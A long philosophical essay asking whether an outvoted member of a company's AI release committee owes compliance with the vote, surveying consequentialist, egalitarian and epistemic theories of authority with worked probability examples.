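One explanation is that settling a question can be valuable even if people settle it badly. Pinochet's constitution is an example. Nino reports a general opinion in Chile that it helped restrain the government's abuses, because the courts were sometimes inclined to enforce it, and that people won many democratic advances by invoking it in court. Argentina's military junta, by contrast, was extremely reluctant to follow even its own rules.

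This also suggests that Nino's account of coordination is too narrow. The need for a common course of action can give people a reason to comply even when the choice between options matters a great deal.

That reason is limited, however. Nino argues that every government satisfies some interests and frustrates others, so anyone who justifies government by peace and order must say which interests these are supposed to protect. People can then judge the government's decisions by whether they protect those interests. The committee's decisions can be judged in the same way. If the company needs settled decisions so that it can release models safely, a decision to release a dangerous model defeats part of the purpose of settling them.

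The value of settling a disagreement also does not favor voting over other procedures, because a coin toss or an order from the chief executive would settle it too. Hobbes accepts this consequence, since he thinks monarchs and assemblies have the same power as long as they can protect their subjects. If the member has a stronger obligation to follow a vote than a coin toss, the reason must be something other than settlement, such as fairness.

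In a footnote, Nino suggests how far such a duty could extend. A moral person should sometimes follow slightly unjust rules because his example helps to secure general obedience to mostly just laws, unless the injustice outweighs the value of the example. This seems about right for the committee. If the member thinks the majority has chosen an inconvenient launch date or a second-rate plan for monitoring the model, settling the matter is a good enough reason to do her part. But if she has strong evidence that this model will seriously injure people, setting a good example for future votes is not a sufficient reason to help release it.

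Telling an employee that a model's launch "was properly authorised" answers some objections but not others. If she thought that the launch team was acting without permission, or that an executive had bypassed the committee, it would show that she was wrong. It also gives her a reason to ask the committee to reconsider before she acts on her own. But it does not address the objection that the tests were too weak to show that the model is safe, because it only establishes who decided and how, which she already knew when she objected. Her manager would do better to explain why the committee's decision should count for something in this case, perhaps because her colleagues examined the evidence she is worried about, or because a delay would itself put people at risk.

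## Should members comply only when compliance does the most good?

A manager who tells the committee member that a delay would put people at risk gives her a reason to sign that doesn't depend on the vote. On the extreme consequentialist view, only reasons of this kind matter. A member should comply only when complying has the best consequences, and the vote counts only through its effects, such as the plans other people have made because of it.

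### Obedience as a rule of thumb

The English philosopher William Godwin, in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), denied that anyone is ever bound to obey another person or group. He thought that everyone has one duty, to do whatever produces the most general good, and that there is therefore no separate duty of obedience.

Godwin still expected to comply fairly often. If a magistrate summoned him to answer a charge of libel, which he did not think should be a crime, he would go, perhaps because the courtroom was the best place to argue against the charge or because staying away would disturb the peace for nothing. He criticised Quakers who refused to pay church tithes and let an official seize their goods, since they lost the money either way. But he compared such compliance to planning to go south and running north because a wild beast left him no choice. Elsewhere in the book,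 he says that each person decides by private judgment what is unjust, because nobody has an infallible judge to appeal to, though people should usually resist injustice by argument and rarely by force.

Godwin also allowed people to rely on those who know more than they do. He would trust a builder to build his house, and he thought a soldier satisfied that a war was just could trust the commander about parts of the battle plan the soldier did not understand. On this view, the committee member might defer to a colleague who understands biological risk better than she does, but not to four colleagues merely because there are four of them. Godwin wanted even such trust to be rare, partly because he valued independent judgment highly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* says that he could not separate utility from the growth of truth and wisdom, so his position looks more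 like perfectionism, which aims at human excellence, than utilitarianism.

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, defends a purer version, extreme utilitarianism (now usually called act utilitarianism), in which each action is judged by its own consequences and rules such as "keep promises" are rules of thumb. These rules save time, as when someone sees a stranger drowning and has to jump in at once. They also protect people from their own bias. Smart's example is an unhappily married man considering divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children. He is more likely to do what is best by following ordinary morality than by trying to calculate.

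The committee member has just lost an argument about her own area of work, so she has a similar reason to distrust her calculations. The majority may also have reason to distrust theirs if their bonuses depend on the launch.

### The would-be dictator

Richard Arneson (2004) applies the same standard to political institutions in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*. A character in Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle* declares that things belong to the people who are good for them, and Arneson accepts this principle for political power. In his view, nobody has a right to a share of power by birth, whether as a noble or as an equal citizen. A person has a right to it only as far as giving it to her has the best consequences overall.

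Arneson still calls himself a democrat. His earlier paper *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* (2003) argues that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it has better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers some evidence for this, citing the economist Amartya Sen's claim that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has had a substantial famine, because its politicians have an incentive to respond to the poor.

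This theory is about which institutions to have, so someone could accept it and still think people should obey good institutions when they make bad decisions. Arneson goes further and holds that anyone able to put the correct policy into effect should do so, a view González-Ricoy criticises. On Arneson's view, the committee member should stop the launch if she is right about the model and able to stop it.

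The political philosopher Brian Barry had described the implications of such a view in *Political Argument* (1965). A person whose principles make no reference to what others think is saying that her policy should prevail even if no one else shares them. "You are in effect setting yourself up as a dictator", Barry wrote. She will probably never have the power to overrule everyone else, but she is saying that she would use it if she had it.

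Arneson can accept nearly all of this. González-Ricoy notes that Arneson and other instrumentalists say they support democracy only contingently. If nobody has a basic right to a share of power, overruling a majority does not in itself wrong its members, and people may dislike dictators mainly because dictators tend to rule badly. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) imagines a leader without rivals who uses her power to keep everyone else on equal terms. He compares this with Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where a stable Protestant majority could subordinate Catholics by law although every Catholic had a vote. He argues that if the aim is for people to live as equals, the leader's society might come closer to it than Northern Ireland did.

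That is a fair answer to the charge that the view is undemocratic, but it does not help a member who is unsure whether she is right. Arneson's advice is about the correct policy, not the policy she thinks is correct. If she has misread the safety tests, she will be just as confident that the advice applies to her as someone who has read them properly. She can therefore use the advice only if it takes into account how likely she is to be wrong.

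### Weighing defiance

Suppose that defying the committee gains 10 units of good if its decision is wrong and costs 8 if the decision is right, because people lose a useful product. Defiance also costs 3 either way, because colleagues can no longer rely on one another to carry out decisions. If complying counts as zero and the member's confidence that the committee is wrong is *p*, the expected value of defiance is:

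10*p* − 8(1 − *p*) − 3 = 18*p* − 11

At 60% confidence this is 6 − 3.2 − 3 = −0.2, so she should comply even though she thinks the committee is probably wrong. At 70% it is 7 − 2.4 − 3 = 1.6, so she should defy the committee. The break-even point is about 61%.

These figures hold her confidence fixed, but the vote itself may be a reason to lower it, and so may the kind of bias Smart describes. If people who feel 70% sure after losing an argument are right only 60% of the time, she should use the lower number and comply.

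She could also ask the committee to reconsider. Suppose that asking lowers the value of the outcome by 1, has an even chance of reversing a wrong decision and never reverses a right one. At 70% confidence, asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 2.5, which is higher than that of defiance. Consequentialists therefore have good reasons to comply with many decisions they think mistaken, and to argue before they defy the rest.

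Their advice is very sensitive to the numbers, however.

| Case | Gain if the committee is wrong | Cost if it is right | Lost coordination | Defy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open defiance | 10 | 8 | 3 | 61% |
| Defiance that nobody discovers | 10 | 8 | 0 | 44% |
| Open defiance, ten times the harm at stake | 100 | 8 | 3 | 10% |

A member who is 45% confident that the committee is wrong thinks it is more likely to be right, but according to the calculation she should still disable the launch, as long as nobody finds out. Smart accepts this sort of conclusion. He imagines promising a dying friend on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Once rescued, he could do more good by giving the money to a hospital, and nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it would not weaken anyone's faith in promises. He concludes that he ought to give the money to the hospital,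 although he admits that he would probably keep his word.

Smart adds that if other people found out, they would be rational to condemn him, because condemning an act has consequences of its own. The company could likewise be right to dismiss the member for a secret act of sabotage that she was right to commit. These judgments are consistent, but they imply that her colleagues have no complaint on their own behalf. Most people would think she had wronged them by pretending to accept the vote. A consequentialist can reply that secrets usually come out and that people who sabotage launches when they feel safe are dangerous to work with. Both claims are true, but they make what she owes her colleagues depend on her chances of being caught.

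The case with ten times the harm is harder to dismiss. If a model might injure a great many people, a 10% chance that the committee is wrong seems a good reason to act. But employees can nearly always imagine a disaster large enough to justify defiance, whether they fear releasing the model or delaying it.

### When several people can act alone

There is a further reason for caution when more than one person can act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which each member can do something that affects everyone, whatever the others think. The members all want what is best for everyone, but they estimate the effects differently, so whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic member. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but Thomas Austin, a grazier, was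 the one who thought that a few would do little harm. He released them in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If five people can each carry out a harmful plan alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they voted and followed the majority, at least three would have to make the mistake for the plan to go ahead, and the probability would fall below 1%.

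Bostrom and colleagues give a more general model. A plan has a true value *V*\*, and each person's estimate is *V*\* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one person thinks a harmful plan is good is 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), and the chance that at least one of *N* people does is:

1 − *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the plan's true value is −1, one person has about a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

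The unilateralist's curse also arises when each person can block a plan. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agreed to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed there. If the launch needs five signatures, and each signatory has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking that a beneficial release is harmful, at least one will block it about 41% of the time. An outvoted member whose signature is required is in the giantess's position, and her caution about the model does not exempt her from the curse.

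The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, which says that people in such situations should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They could share their evidence and try to agree. They could also discount their own estimates, as a sensible bidder does at an auction because she will win only if everyone else thinks the item is worth less. In one version of the model, where plans are as likely to be bad as good, a person should act alone only if her estimate of the plan's value exceeds 0.54 when two people can act, or 1 when four can. The committee member would ask how bad the release is likely to be if she is the most pessimistic of those who could stop it.

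Alternatively, the group could adopt a rule about who decides, which each member follows even if she still disagrees. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias. A majority vote is better because one person's wild estimate has little effect on the result. This is a strong consequentialist argument for complying with a vote one thinks mistaken, and it doesn't assume that the vote was fair or that anyone promised to respect it.

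### When conformity makes things worse

The argument depends on whose votes count. If several companies could release similar models, a vote inside one of them does not remove the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about countries. When each country follows its own laws, the one most eager for a dangerous project will probably allow it. Similarly, if the outvoted member works for the most optimistic company in the industry, complying with her committee helps that company act unilaterally. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the vote should perhaps include everyone the plan would affect, or everyone competent to judge it. A committee of seven employees includes few of the people the model might harm.

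Majorities also correct mistakes only if the members' errors are at least partly independent. If all seven relied on the same flawed test, or if they all stand to gain from an early launch, a vote gives much less protection against mistakes.

Conformity can be the wrong policy when staying silent is the mistake that can't be undone. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, the company cannot recall it after release, and each of five engineers has an independent 30% chance of recognising the danger. If any of them may call for a pause, there is an 83% chance that someone will. If they wait until three of the five agree, the chance is only 16%. A mistaken pause might lose a few days of testing, whereas a missed flaw could cause permanent harm, so the company should want any one engineer to be able to call for a pause. The case for acting alone is weaker if the act is itself irreversible, such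 as publishing details that would help people misuse the model.

History gives some support to people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so in an imaginary vote they would have decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not clear whether history would have gone better if everyone had conformed. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission to argue against them.

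They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg to publish. They also argue that the curse could be real even if unilateral action has mostly been beneficial, because other pressures may have made people too reluctant to act alone. This last reply limits how far their principle applies in a company. Employees who might lose their jobs for stopping a launch already have a strong incentive to conform, and telling them to conform more could make matters worse.

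### Following rules for the sake of their results

Rule consequentialists try to keep the advantages of compliance without asking members to weigh the consequences each time. Bostrom and colleagues describe one version, in which a rule is a genuine moral principle if it belongs to a set of rules whose general acceptance would have consequences at least as good as those of any alternative set. "Carry out your committee's decisions" might be such a rule. If so, the member should sign because the rule requires it, even if signing does slightly more harm than good this time.

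Smart calls this theory restricted utilitarianism and thinks it leads to "superstitious rule-worship". He imagines sailors who navigate with an almanac that is right 99% of the time. A sailor who has no time to calculate his position should trust the almanac. But if he has done the full calculation, is sure of it and finds the almanac wrong, it would be absurd to follow the almanac anyway. Similarly, if the member knows that signing will cause avoidable misery, it is hard to see why she should sign just because signing usually does good.

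The obvious repair is to add exceptions, but this eventually turns the rule into the view it was meant to replace. The rule might first become "carry out the committee's decisions unless the model is likely to injure people", and then gain another exception for each further case in which refusing would do more good. It ends up as "carry out the committee's decisions unless refusing would have better consequences". Oxford University Press' *Study Questions* on Smart's essay summarise his related argument that restricted utilitarianism collapses into extreme utilitarianism if the rules include one requiring people to do whatever has the best results.

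A rule consequentialist can resist the collapse by judging a rule by what happens when fallible people accept it. If everyone in the company accepted "comply unless refusing would be better", biased and overconfident members would refuse too often. A simpler rule with fewer exceptions could therefore have better results. But this explains why the company should teach the simpler rule, and Smart's sailor could agree and still ask why he should follow the almanac on the day he knows it is wrong.

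Two-level theories answer that people should rarely trust the feeling that they know. The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), distinguished the intuitive level, at which people follow firm general principles in daily life, from the critical level, at which they choose those principles by their consequences. A member could decide in a calm week that she will carry out votes she disagrees with, and then not reopen the question on the evening before a launch. (Julian Nida-Rümelin reaches a similar result without consequentialism, by arguing that an act can be rational because it fits a wider pattern the agent endorses.)

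Smart could accept most of this. He agrees that the sailor should stick to the almanac if he is likely to make a mistake in his own calculation, and that a person who suspects herself of bias should keep to the conventional rule. They still disagree about the rare case in which someone has good reason to be sure of her own judgment. If two-level theorists let her break the rule, they give the same advice as Smart; otherwise, they are open to his charge of rule-worship.

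A company can make such cases rarer by choosing exceptions that people can check without estimating all the consequences. For example, members might carry out a vote unless a new test has failed since the meeting, someone withheld results from the committee, or the release falls outside the committee's remit. It is much easier to establish whether a test has failed than whether refusal would do more good, so members can apply the rule without going back to case-by-case judgment. Under this rule, a member would still have to sign even if she had excellent evidence of a grave danger, provided her colleagues had seen all of it and voted for release. An exception for grave danger would let her refuse, but she would have to judge how grave the danger was, which is what the committee had disagreed about.

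## Does an equal vote oblige the people who lost it?

Egalitarian theories of authority base the duty to comply on the equal standing of the people who took part in a decision. On these theories, the outvoted committee member owes it to her colleagues to go along with the vote because each of them had the same say she did. The duty does not depend on whether compliance does the most good this time, and it can hold even if release was the wrong choice.

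### A fair compromise

Peter Singer made an early version of this argument in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973). He imagines student associations that have to choose newspapers for a common room. In one, a self-appointed leader chooses, while in another every member has a vote. His case for obeying the vote runs roughly as follows:

1. When people disagree about what to do together, each has as good a claim as the others to get their way.
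2. They cannot all get their way, so unless they compromise, the strongest will.
3. An equal vote is a fair compromise, because it gives nobody an advantage.
4. Anyone who ignores the result is claiming more than an equal share of power.
5. So each member owes it to the others to accept the result.

The duty survives a mistaken result because of what the members gave up. Each agreed not to insist on their own view of the merits, and someone who complies only when the majority is right has given up nothing. A member who didn't bother to vote has the same duty, since the compromise offered him an equal share of power too. (Singer adds a separate argument, closer to consent, that people who do vote lead others to expect them to accept the result.)

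The first premise is plausible for newspapers, where one reader's taste counts for as much as another's. It is less plausible for safety tests, because a member who has studied the results may have a better claim to decide than one who has not. Singer could answer that people who disagree about the tests will probably also disagree about who understands them best, and so need a compromise on that too.

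In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron defends majority voting as a way of respecting people who disagree. They need a common course of action, and a vote lets them choose one without pretending that anyone's objections have gone away. Waldron also argues that another rule could give a person's view more weight than majority voting does only by giving it more weight than someone else's. In *Majority Rule*, Novak (2014) objects that this holds only if the rule requires a majority of everyone entitled to vote. Suppose the release committee needs only four of its seven members present, and three opponents of release are away. The other four could approve the release by 3 to 1, although four members oppose it.

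Even if everyone votes, respect may explain only why the committee should vote, not why the losers should comply. Daniel Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, cites a passage in which Waldron says legislation gets its authority mainly from the urgency of what people have to do together. On that view, the outvoted member's duty is to the people who need the task done. The duty still holds when the decision is mistaken only if a flawed common plan is better than none, which is doubtful when a launch could wait.

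### Is disobedience an insult?

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), Thomas Christiano restates his theory from *The authority of democracy* (2004), which ties respect more closely to obedience. He thinks people have a fundamental interest in seeing that their society treats them as equals. But they disagree about what equal treatment requires, and all of them make mistakes. Someone who imposed the right policy on the others might be treating them as equals, but they couldn't see that, whereas they can all see that each vote counts the same. A person who overrides the result therefore treats her own judgment as superior to everyone else's, and each citizen owes it to the rest not to do that. The duty holds even when the decision is mistaken, because people would disagree about which decisions were mistaken.

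Equality also limits the duty. Christiano gives the example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. He argues that if every democratic decision had some weight, this wrong might be too small to outweigh it. He concludes that a decision to exclude the citizen has no authority at all. Likewise, if the four who favoured release also voted to exclude the three dissenters from the next meeting, the dissenters would have no duty to stay away.

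Thinking one's own judgment better is less clearly an insult. Christiano claims that people who rank one person's judgment above others' in effect rank that person's interests above others' too. A book extract on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) disputes this. His main argument seems to be that people are biased towards themselves, so those whose judgment counts for more will use their power for their own benefit. But a patient can think that a surgeon knows more about surgery without thinking that the surgeon's health matters more. Bias is a reason to distrust whoever stands to gain. If the majority's bonuses depend on the launch and the dissenter gains nothing by stopping it, the bias argument counts against the majority more than against her.

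Viehoff argues that disobedience need not involve claiming special status. The committee member's reason for refusing is that the model is unsafe, not that she believes it is. If she has misread the tests, she never had that reason. She denies that her colleagues' opinions alone can give her a duty, but she doesn't claim that her own opinion can create one either. She could even accept that everyone should follow the same rule, such as "follow the vote unless the result is unjust". People would often misapply this rule, but that is an objection to its consequences and doesn't show that anyone who follows it is disrespectful.

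He also doubts that people respect someone's judgment by obeying it. Respect for a colleague's ability to judge might require the others to let her speak, listen to her arguments and give her a vote, but it does not normally require them to do whatever she concludes. The outvoted member also cannot comply out of respect for the majority being right, since she thinks they are wrong and they know she does.

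These objections are convincing against the claim that disobedience insults other people's judgment, but they are weaker against Singer's argument, which is about who gets their way. If the member disables the launch, one person has decided for seven, even if she is very modest about her own judgment.

### Unequal power

Viehoff's own argument is about power. He describes a married couple who have the same rights and care equally about each other's interests. But one has far more resources and can use offers and threats to settle most questions about their life together. He thinks they are not equals, even if the stronger partner always aims at their common good. People who want to relate as equals have to set such advantages aside.

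Members can easily avoid subjecting one another to their power when they agree or don't need to act together. If they disagree and still need a common plan, they can't each follow their own view, and they must not let the stronger side win. They need a decision that nobody controlled more than anyone else, and they have to treat it as binding. Viehoff calls this "coordination without subjection".

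He uses a tax code to show how this differs from ordinary coordination. Suppose the code would be slightly better if it exempted one particular woman, and she could exempt herself by not paying. Everyone else would go on paying, so the need for a common scheme gives her no reason to pay. But she would be using a power over the scheme that her fellow citizens lack.

If the launch cannot go ahead without the committee member's signature, she is in a similar position. All three dissenters think the vote was wrong, but she can reverse it by not signing. On Viehoff's account, she owes it to her colleagues not to use this advantage to get the outcome she voted for. The advantage is just as unequal if she is right about the model, so she has this duty even if the decision was mistaken. But if someone else can sign instead, refusing would not reverse the decision, and the argument gives her much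 less reason to sign. It supports a duty not to block the decision more strongly than a duty to help carry it out.

Even if she promises to respect all but the worst votes, her standing threat to disobey gives her more power than the others have. Viehoff therefore thinks she should ask whether a general rule allowing people to disobey in such circumstances would do enough good to justify the loss of equality, not just whether disobedience would do good this time. He accepts that equality can be outweighed, so a procedure that is too likely to produce wrong decisions has no authority of this kind.

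Niko Kolodny defends a related view in "Rule over None" (2014), which bases democracy on people's interest in not being anyone's social inferior. A person who loses an equal vote has to live with the result, but she isn't subordinate to any individual, because nobody had a greater opportunity to influence it. If she then blocks the decision, the others' votes count only when she allows it. Here too, she owes the duty to the people who shared the vote, whether or not they were right. Viehoff appeals to the value of relationships such as friendship and fellow citizenship, whereas Kolodny starts from a complaint about inferiority, which people can have even if they don't want a relationship, so his view is easier to apply to colleagues who dislike each other.

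On Viehoff's argument, the majority must also consider other people's interests. A relationship between equals is valuable partly because they care about one another's interests, so a decision loses its special authority if people vote only for their own benefit. If the four voted for release only to secure their bonuses, this argument would not oblige the outvoted member to comply. She would need good evidence of their motives, however, since people who lose votes are quick to suspect the winners of selfishness.

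### Permanent minorities and lotteries

An equal vote may give some people no influence. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes a group of nine in which the same five people always vote together. The other four may sometimes want what the five want, but their votes never affect the result. He compares asking them to accept majority rule with asking someone to settle a disagreement by tossing a biased coin.

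Saunders's alternative is lottery voting. Everyone votes, then someone draws one vote at random and the group adopts that voter's choice. Each voter has the same chance of deciding the question, and an option's chance of winning is proportional to its support. He compares the results for eight people who make eight decisions and split 5 to 3 along the same lines each time.

| Procedure | Decisions won by each of the five | Decisions won by each of the three | Total |
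|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Proportional shares | 5 | 3 | 34 |

Majority rule gives people their way more often in total, but three of them never get it. Lottery voting tends towards the proportional result over many decisions, but does not guarantee it.

Drawing a vote at random seems reckless for a safety decision. If six of the seven committee members thought a model was dangerous and one wanted to release it, the company would have a 14% chance of releasing it. Saunders would not recommend lottery voting here. He thinks it is worth considering only when majority rule would shut out a persistent minority, and that it suits conflicts of interest where no option is terrible, not disputes about facts.

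His objection still matters for the theory because it shows that equality alone does not favour the majority. Defenders of majority rule often cite a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May. He proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only method that always gives a result (if only a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and makes an option that is tied or ahead the outright winner if one more voter switches to it. But as Saunders points out, the theorem covers only methods that do not involve chance. A company might also reject the condition that both options be treated alike, and require five votes to release a model but only three to delay it, because it thinks a mistaken release is harder to undo.

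Viehoff accepts that a coin toss could be binding for the same reason as a vote. He thinks groups have other reasons to prefer voting, for example that it may produce better decisions. Equality can therefore explain why members should follow whichever equal procedure their group has adopted, but neither equality nor the value of settling a question explains why a vote should bind them more than a coin toss would.

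A permanent minority has less reason to obey. Suppose the committee's four product managers always outvote its three safety specialists. The specialists may keep losing because their arguments are poor, which is not unjust. But if the managers vote as a bloc whatever the evidence, the specialists have votes but no influence, and it is hard to see how obedience preserves their equality. They would have a good case for a different rule, such as a veto when a model fails certain tests.

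### Equal votes inside a company

Some philosophers who defend political equality do not think it gives people much reason to obey. Marmor (2003), in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, follows Raz in holding that people's main reason to follow a decision is that it is sound. He imagines a father who books a skiing holiday without consulting his teenage daughter. She will enjoy it, so the decision is sound and she has good reason to go. She can legitimately complain that he didn't ask her, but that does not settle whether she should go. Marmor allows that fairness may affect people's reasons to comply when a decision is wrong on its merits, which is the outvoted member's situation, though he considers this more problematic.

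Marmor also thinks that equal respect does not by itself justify an equal vote. Respect for autonomy matters most where it is more important for people to choose for themselves than to choose correctly, as with a career, and many political decisions are not like that. He argues instead that citizens have an equal claim to political power because politics distributes scarce resources and opportunities that affect how everyone can live. He does not apply this argument without qualification to a faculty meeting or a condominium association, and it fits a release committee even less well. The committee's members are not distributing such opportunities among themselves, and the company gives them votes because it wants their judgment. That weakens the claim that each member has a right to a vote, but once they share a decision as equals, Viehoff's objection to overriding it can still apply.

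Christiano thinks equal votes especially suit people who have roughly equal stakes in the decisions they make together. Citizens of a modern state often have such stakes, because so much of their lives depends on the same laws and public services. The people affected by a model's release have unequal stakes. A committee member may lose a bonus, a shareholder may lose money, and someone who never uses the model may be injured.

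Of the common ways to decide on a release, a committee vote has the strongest egalitarian claim, but only among the seven people who voted. An engineer who had no vote isn't claiming more than his share of it when he refuses to load the model onto the servers. He may have some reason not to sabotage the launch on the dissenters' behalf, since he would be using his access to let three members prevail over four. But this reason comes from the members' equality with one another. If he has a duty to do the work, it must come from something else, such as his contract.

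The chief executive might instead decide after consulting the same seven people. This avoids the daughter's complaint, but consulting people does not give them an equal say. Viehoff allows that an impartial arbitrator can preserve equality between people in dispute, because neither side controls the result. A chief executive could occasionally arbitrate between two departments in this way. More often, she wants the launch herself and has power over everyone she consults, so an employee who refuses her order does not upset an equal distribution of power. Kolodny suggests that hierarchy at work may be less objectionable if people can leave, if it covers only part of their lives, and if they control it as equal citizens through the law. These conditions might make it acceptable for her to give orders, but they do not give employees an egalitarian duty to obey.

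If the board decides and its directors have one vote each, an outvoted director is in the same position as the outvoted committee member. Independent directors may also be closer to impartial arbitrators than the chief executive is. But the employees have no equal say in the board's decision, and shareholders usually elect directors with one vote per share. Unequal votes are not always unfair. Novak mentions housing cooperatives that allocate votes by floor area, and Saunders notes that justice may require giving more influence to people with more at stake. That could justify one vote per share if only the shareholders' money were at risk. If a model might injure strangers, they should have a say too, by the same principle. A company could let its employees elect some of the directors. The engineer would then have a small share in the board's decisions and perhaps some egalitarian reason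 to respect them, but people outside the company would still have no vote.

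## Is a reliable procedure a reason to defer to its decisions?

A vote may deserve more deference than a coin toss because it is more likely to be right. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau made an extreme version of this claim in *The Social Contract* (1762). He thought that citizens voting on a law are judging what they all want in common as members of the community, which he called the general will. If the majority disagrees with me, he wrote, "this proves merely that I was in error". On this view, the outvoted committee member has no conflict to resolve, because once she learns that four colleagues disagree, she should conclude that the safety evidence was adequate and sign.

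Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, notes that because Rousseau thinks only correct decisions are legitimate, an outvoted member who still disagrees has to say that the vote was improper, perhaps because the others voted for their own advantage. She cannot say, as outvoted people usually do, that the vote was proper but the result was wrong. John Rawls thought that citizens normally submit their conduct, but not their judgment, to a majority.

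### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to support Rousseau. It concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100%.

Suppose each of the seven committee members is independently right 70% of the time. There are 35 ways to choose four people out of seven, so the chance that exactly four are right is 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³, or 22.7%. The chances for exactly five, six and seven are 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%. The total chance that the majority is right is about 87%.

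The improvement is much smaller if the members are barely better than chance. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, imagines 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time and says the majority is almost certain to be right. The probability is actually about 73%, and it takes around 10,000 people to reach 98%. A committee of seven such people would be right 52% of the time.

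### What the count adds

The 87% figure is an average over every vote the committee might take, including unanimous ones. Once the member knows the count, she can be more precise. Suppose that before the vote, release and delay were equally likely to be correct. In a 4 to 3 vote, three votes on each side cancel out, so the result is worth no more than one person's opinion, and the majority is 70% likely to be right. In general, if each member is right with probability *p* and the majority wins by *m* votes, the odds that it is right are:

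[*p* / (1 − *p*)]ᵐ

| Vote | Chance the majority is right | The same, if one dissenter is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 70% | 38% |
| 5 to 2 | 93% | 77% |
| 6 to 1 | 98.6% | 95% |

The last column applies if the outvoted member is better than her colleagues at judging safety evidence. Taken alone, her vote then has 9 to 1 odds of being right, while each of theirs has 7 to 3. After a 4 to 3 vote, she can accept Condorcet's theorem and still think the majority is probably wrong, but after a 6 to 1 vote she should think that she is probably wrong herself. To rely on the last column, she needs some evidence that she is the better judge, such as a record of past predictions that her colleagues could check.

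These figures also depend on the starting odds. If nine in ten models that reach the committee are safe, a model voted safe by 4 to 3 has about a 95% chance of being safe. If only one in four is safe, the chance after the same vote is 44%.

Even when the majority is probably right, the vote may not justify a release. Suppose the members voted on whether the model is safe, and the company should release a model only if it is at least 95% likely to be safe. With even starting odds, votes of 4 to 3 and 5 to 2 both fall well short of that threshold. The outvoted member could concede that she is probably wrong about the model and still think the company should wait. This is a good argument for requiring more than a bare majority for a release.

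### Shared evidence, incentives and deference

These calculations assume that the members make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all read the same evaluation results. Suppose the results are misleading one time in five, and each member is right 80% of the time when the results are sound and 30% when they are misleading. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 80% of the time. Adding thousands of members would not help, since most would be wrong whenever the results were misleading.

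*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Members of a release committee, for example, become better judges by studying the same tests and discussing them, but they may also acquire the same blind spots.

Shared incentives can do more damage. If the members' bonuses depend on the launch, they may all be inclined to find the evidence adequate. If this leaves each of them only 40% likely to recognise a dangerous model, the majority will recognise one only 29% of the time, because Condorcet's result reverses when voters are worse than chance. Estlund thinks this happens in politics too. In a racist society, for example, voters could easily do worse than a coin toss on questions involving race.

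Deference has a similar effect. If three members always copy the head of the launch team, a 4 to 3 vote amounts to one judgment against three, and the majority is only about 16% likely to be right. But influence isn't always harmful, because a member who changes her mind after checking a colleague's argument has still used her own judgment.

The members must also be answering the same question. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) does not claim that votes are reliable when each person asks what is best for his own group. If two members voted on whether the model is safe and five on whether it would help their departments, the result is weak evidence about safety.

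A company can reduce some of these problems by asking members to write down their judgments before they meet, or by giving some of them results from an outside tester. But the outvoted member may doubt that her colleagues judge better than chance. Estlund argues that the theorem can rarely give a dissenter a good reason to defer, because she has no firmer basis for thinking the voters reliable than for thinking they got this question wrong. His argument is convincing for moral questions, where nobody can look up the answer, but less so where people can compare the committee's long record of votes with what happened after each release.

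### When following the committee works better

Someone can have a reason to believe that the majority is right without having a duty to carry out its decision. Joseph Raz connects the two in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) with what he calls the normal justification thesis. According to this thesis, the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she will better follow the reasons that already apply to her if she accepts his directives as binding than if she tries to follow those reasons herself. Raz thinks this also gives such directives their pre-emptive force.

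If the committee member and her six colleagues are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the thesis supports deferring to the committee, because following it would make her right 87% of the time. The answer is less clear if she is right 90% of the time and the others 70%.

| Her policy | How often she acts correctly |
|---|---|
| Always follow her own judgment | 90% |
| Always follow the committee | 91% |
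| Follow the committee unless she loses 4 to 3 | 93% |

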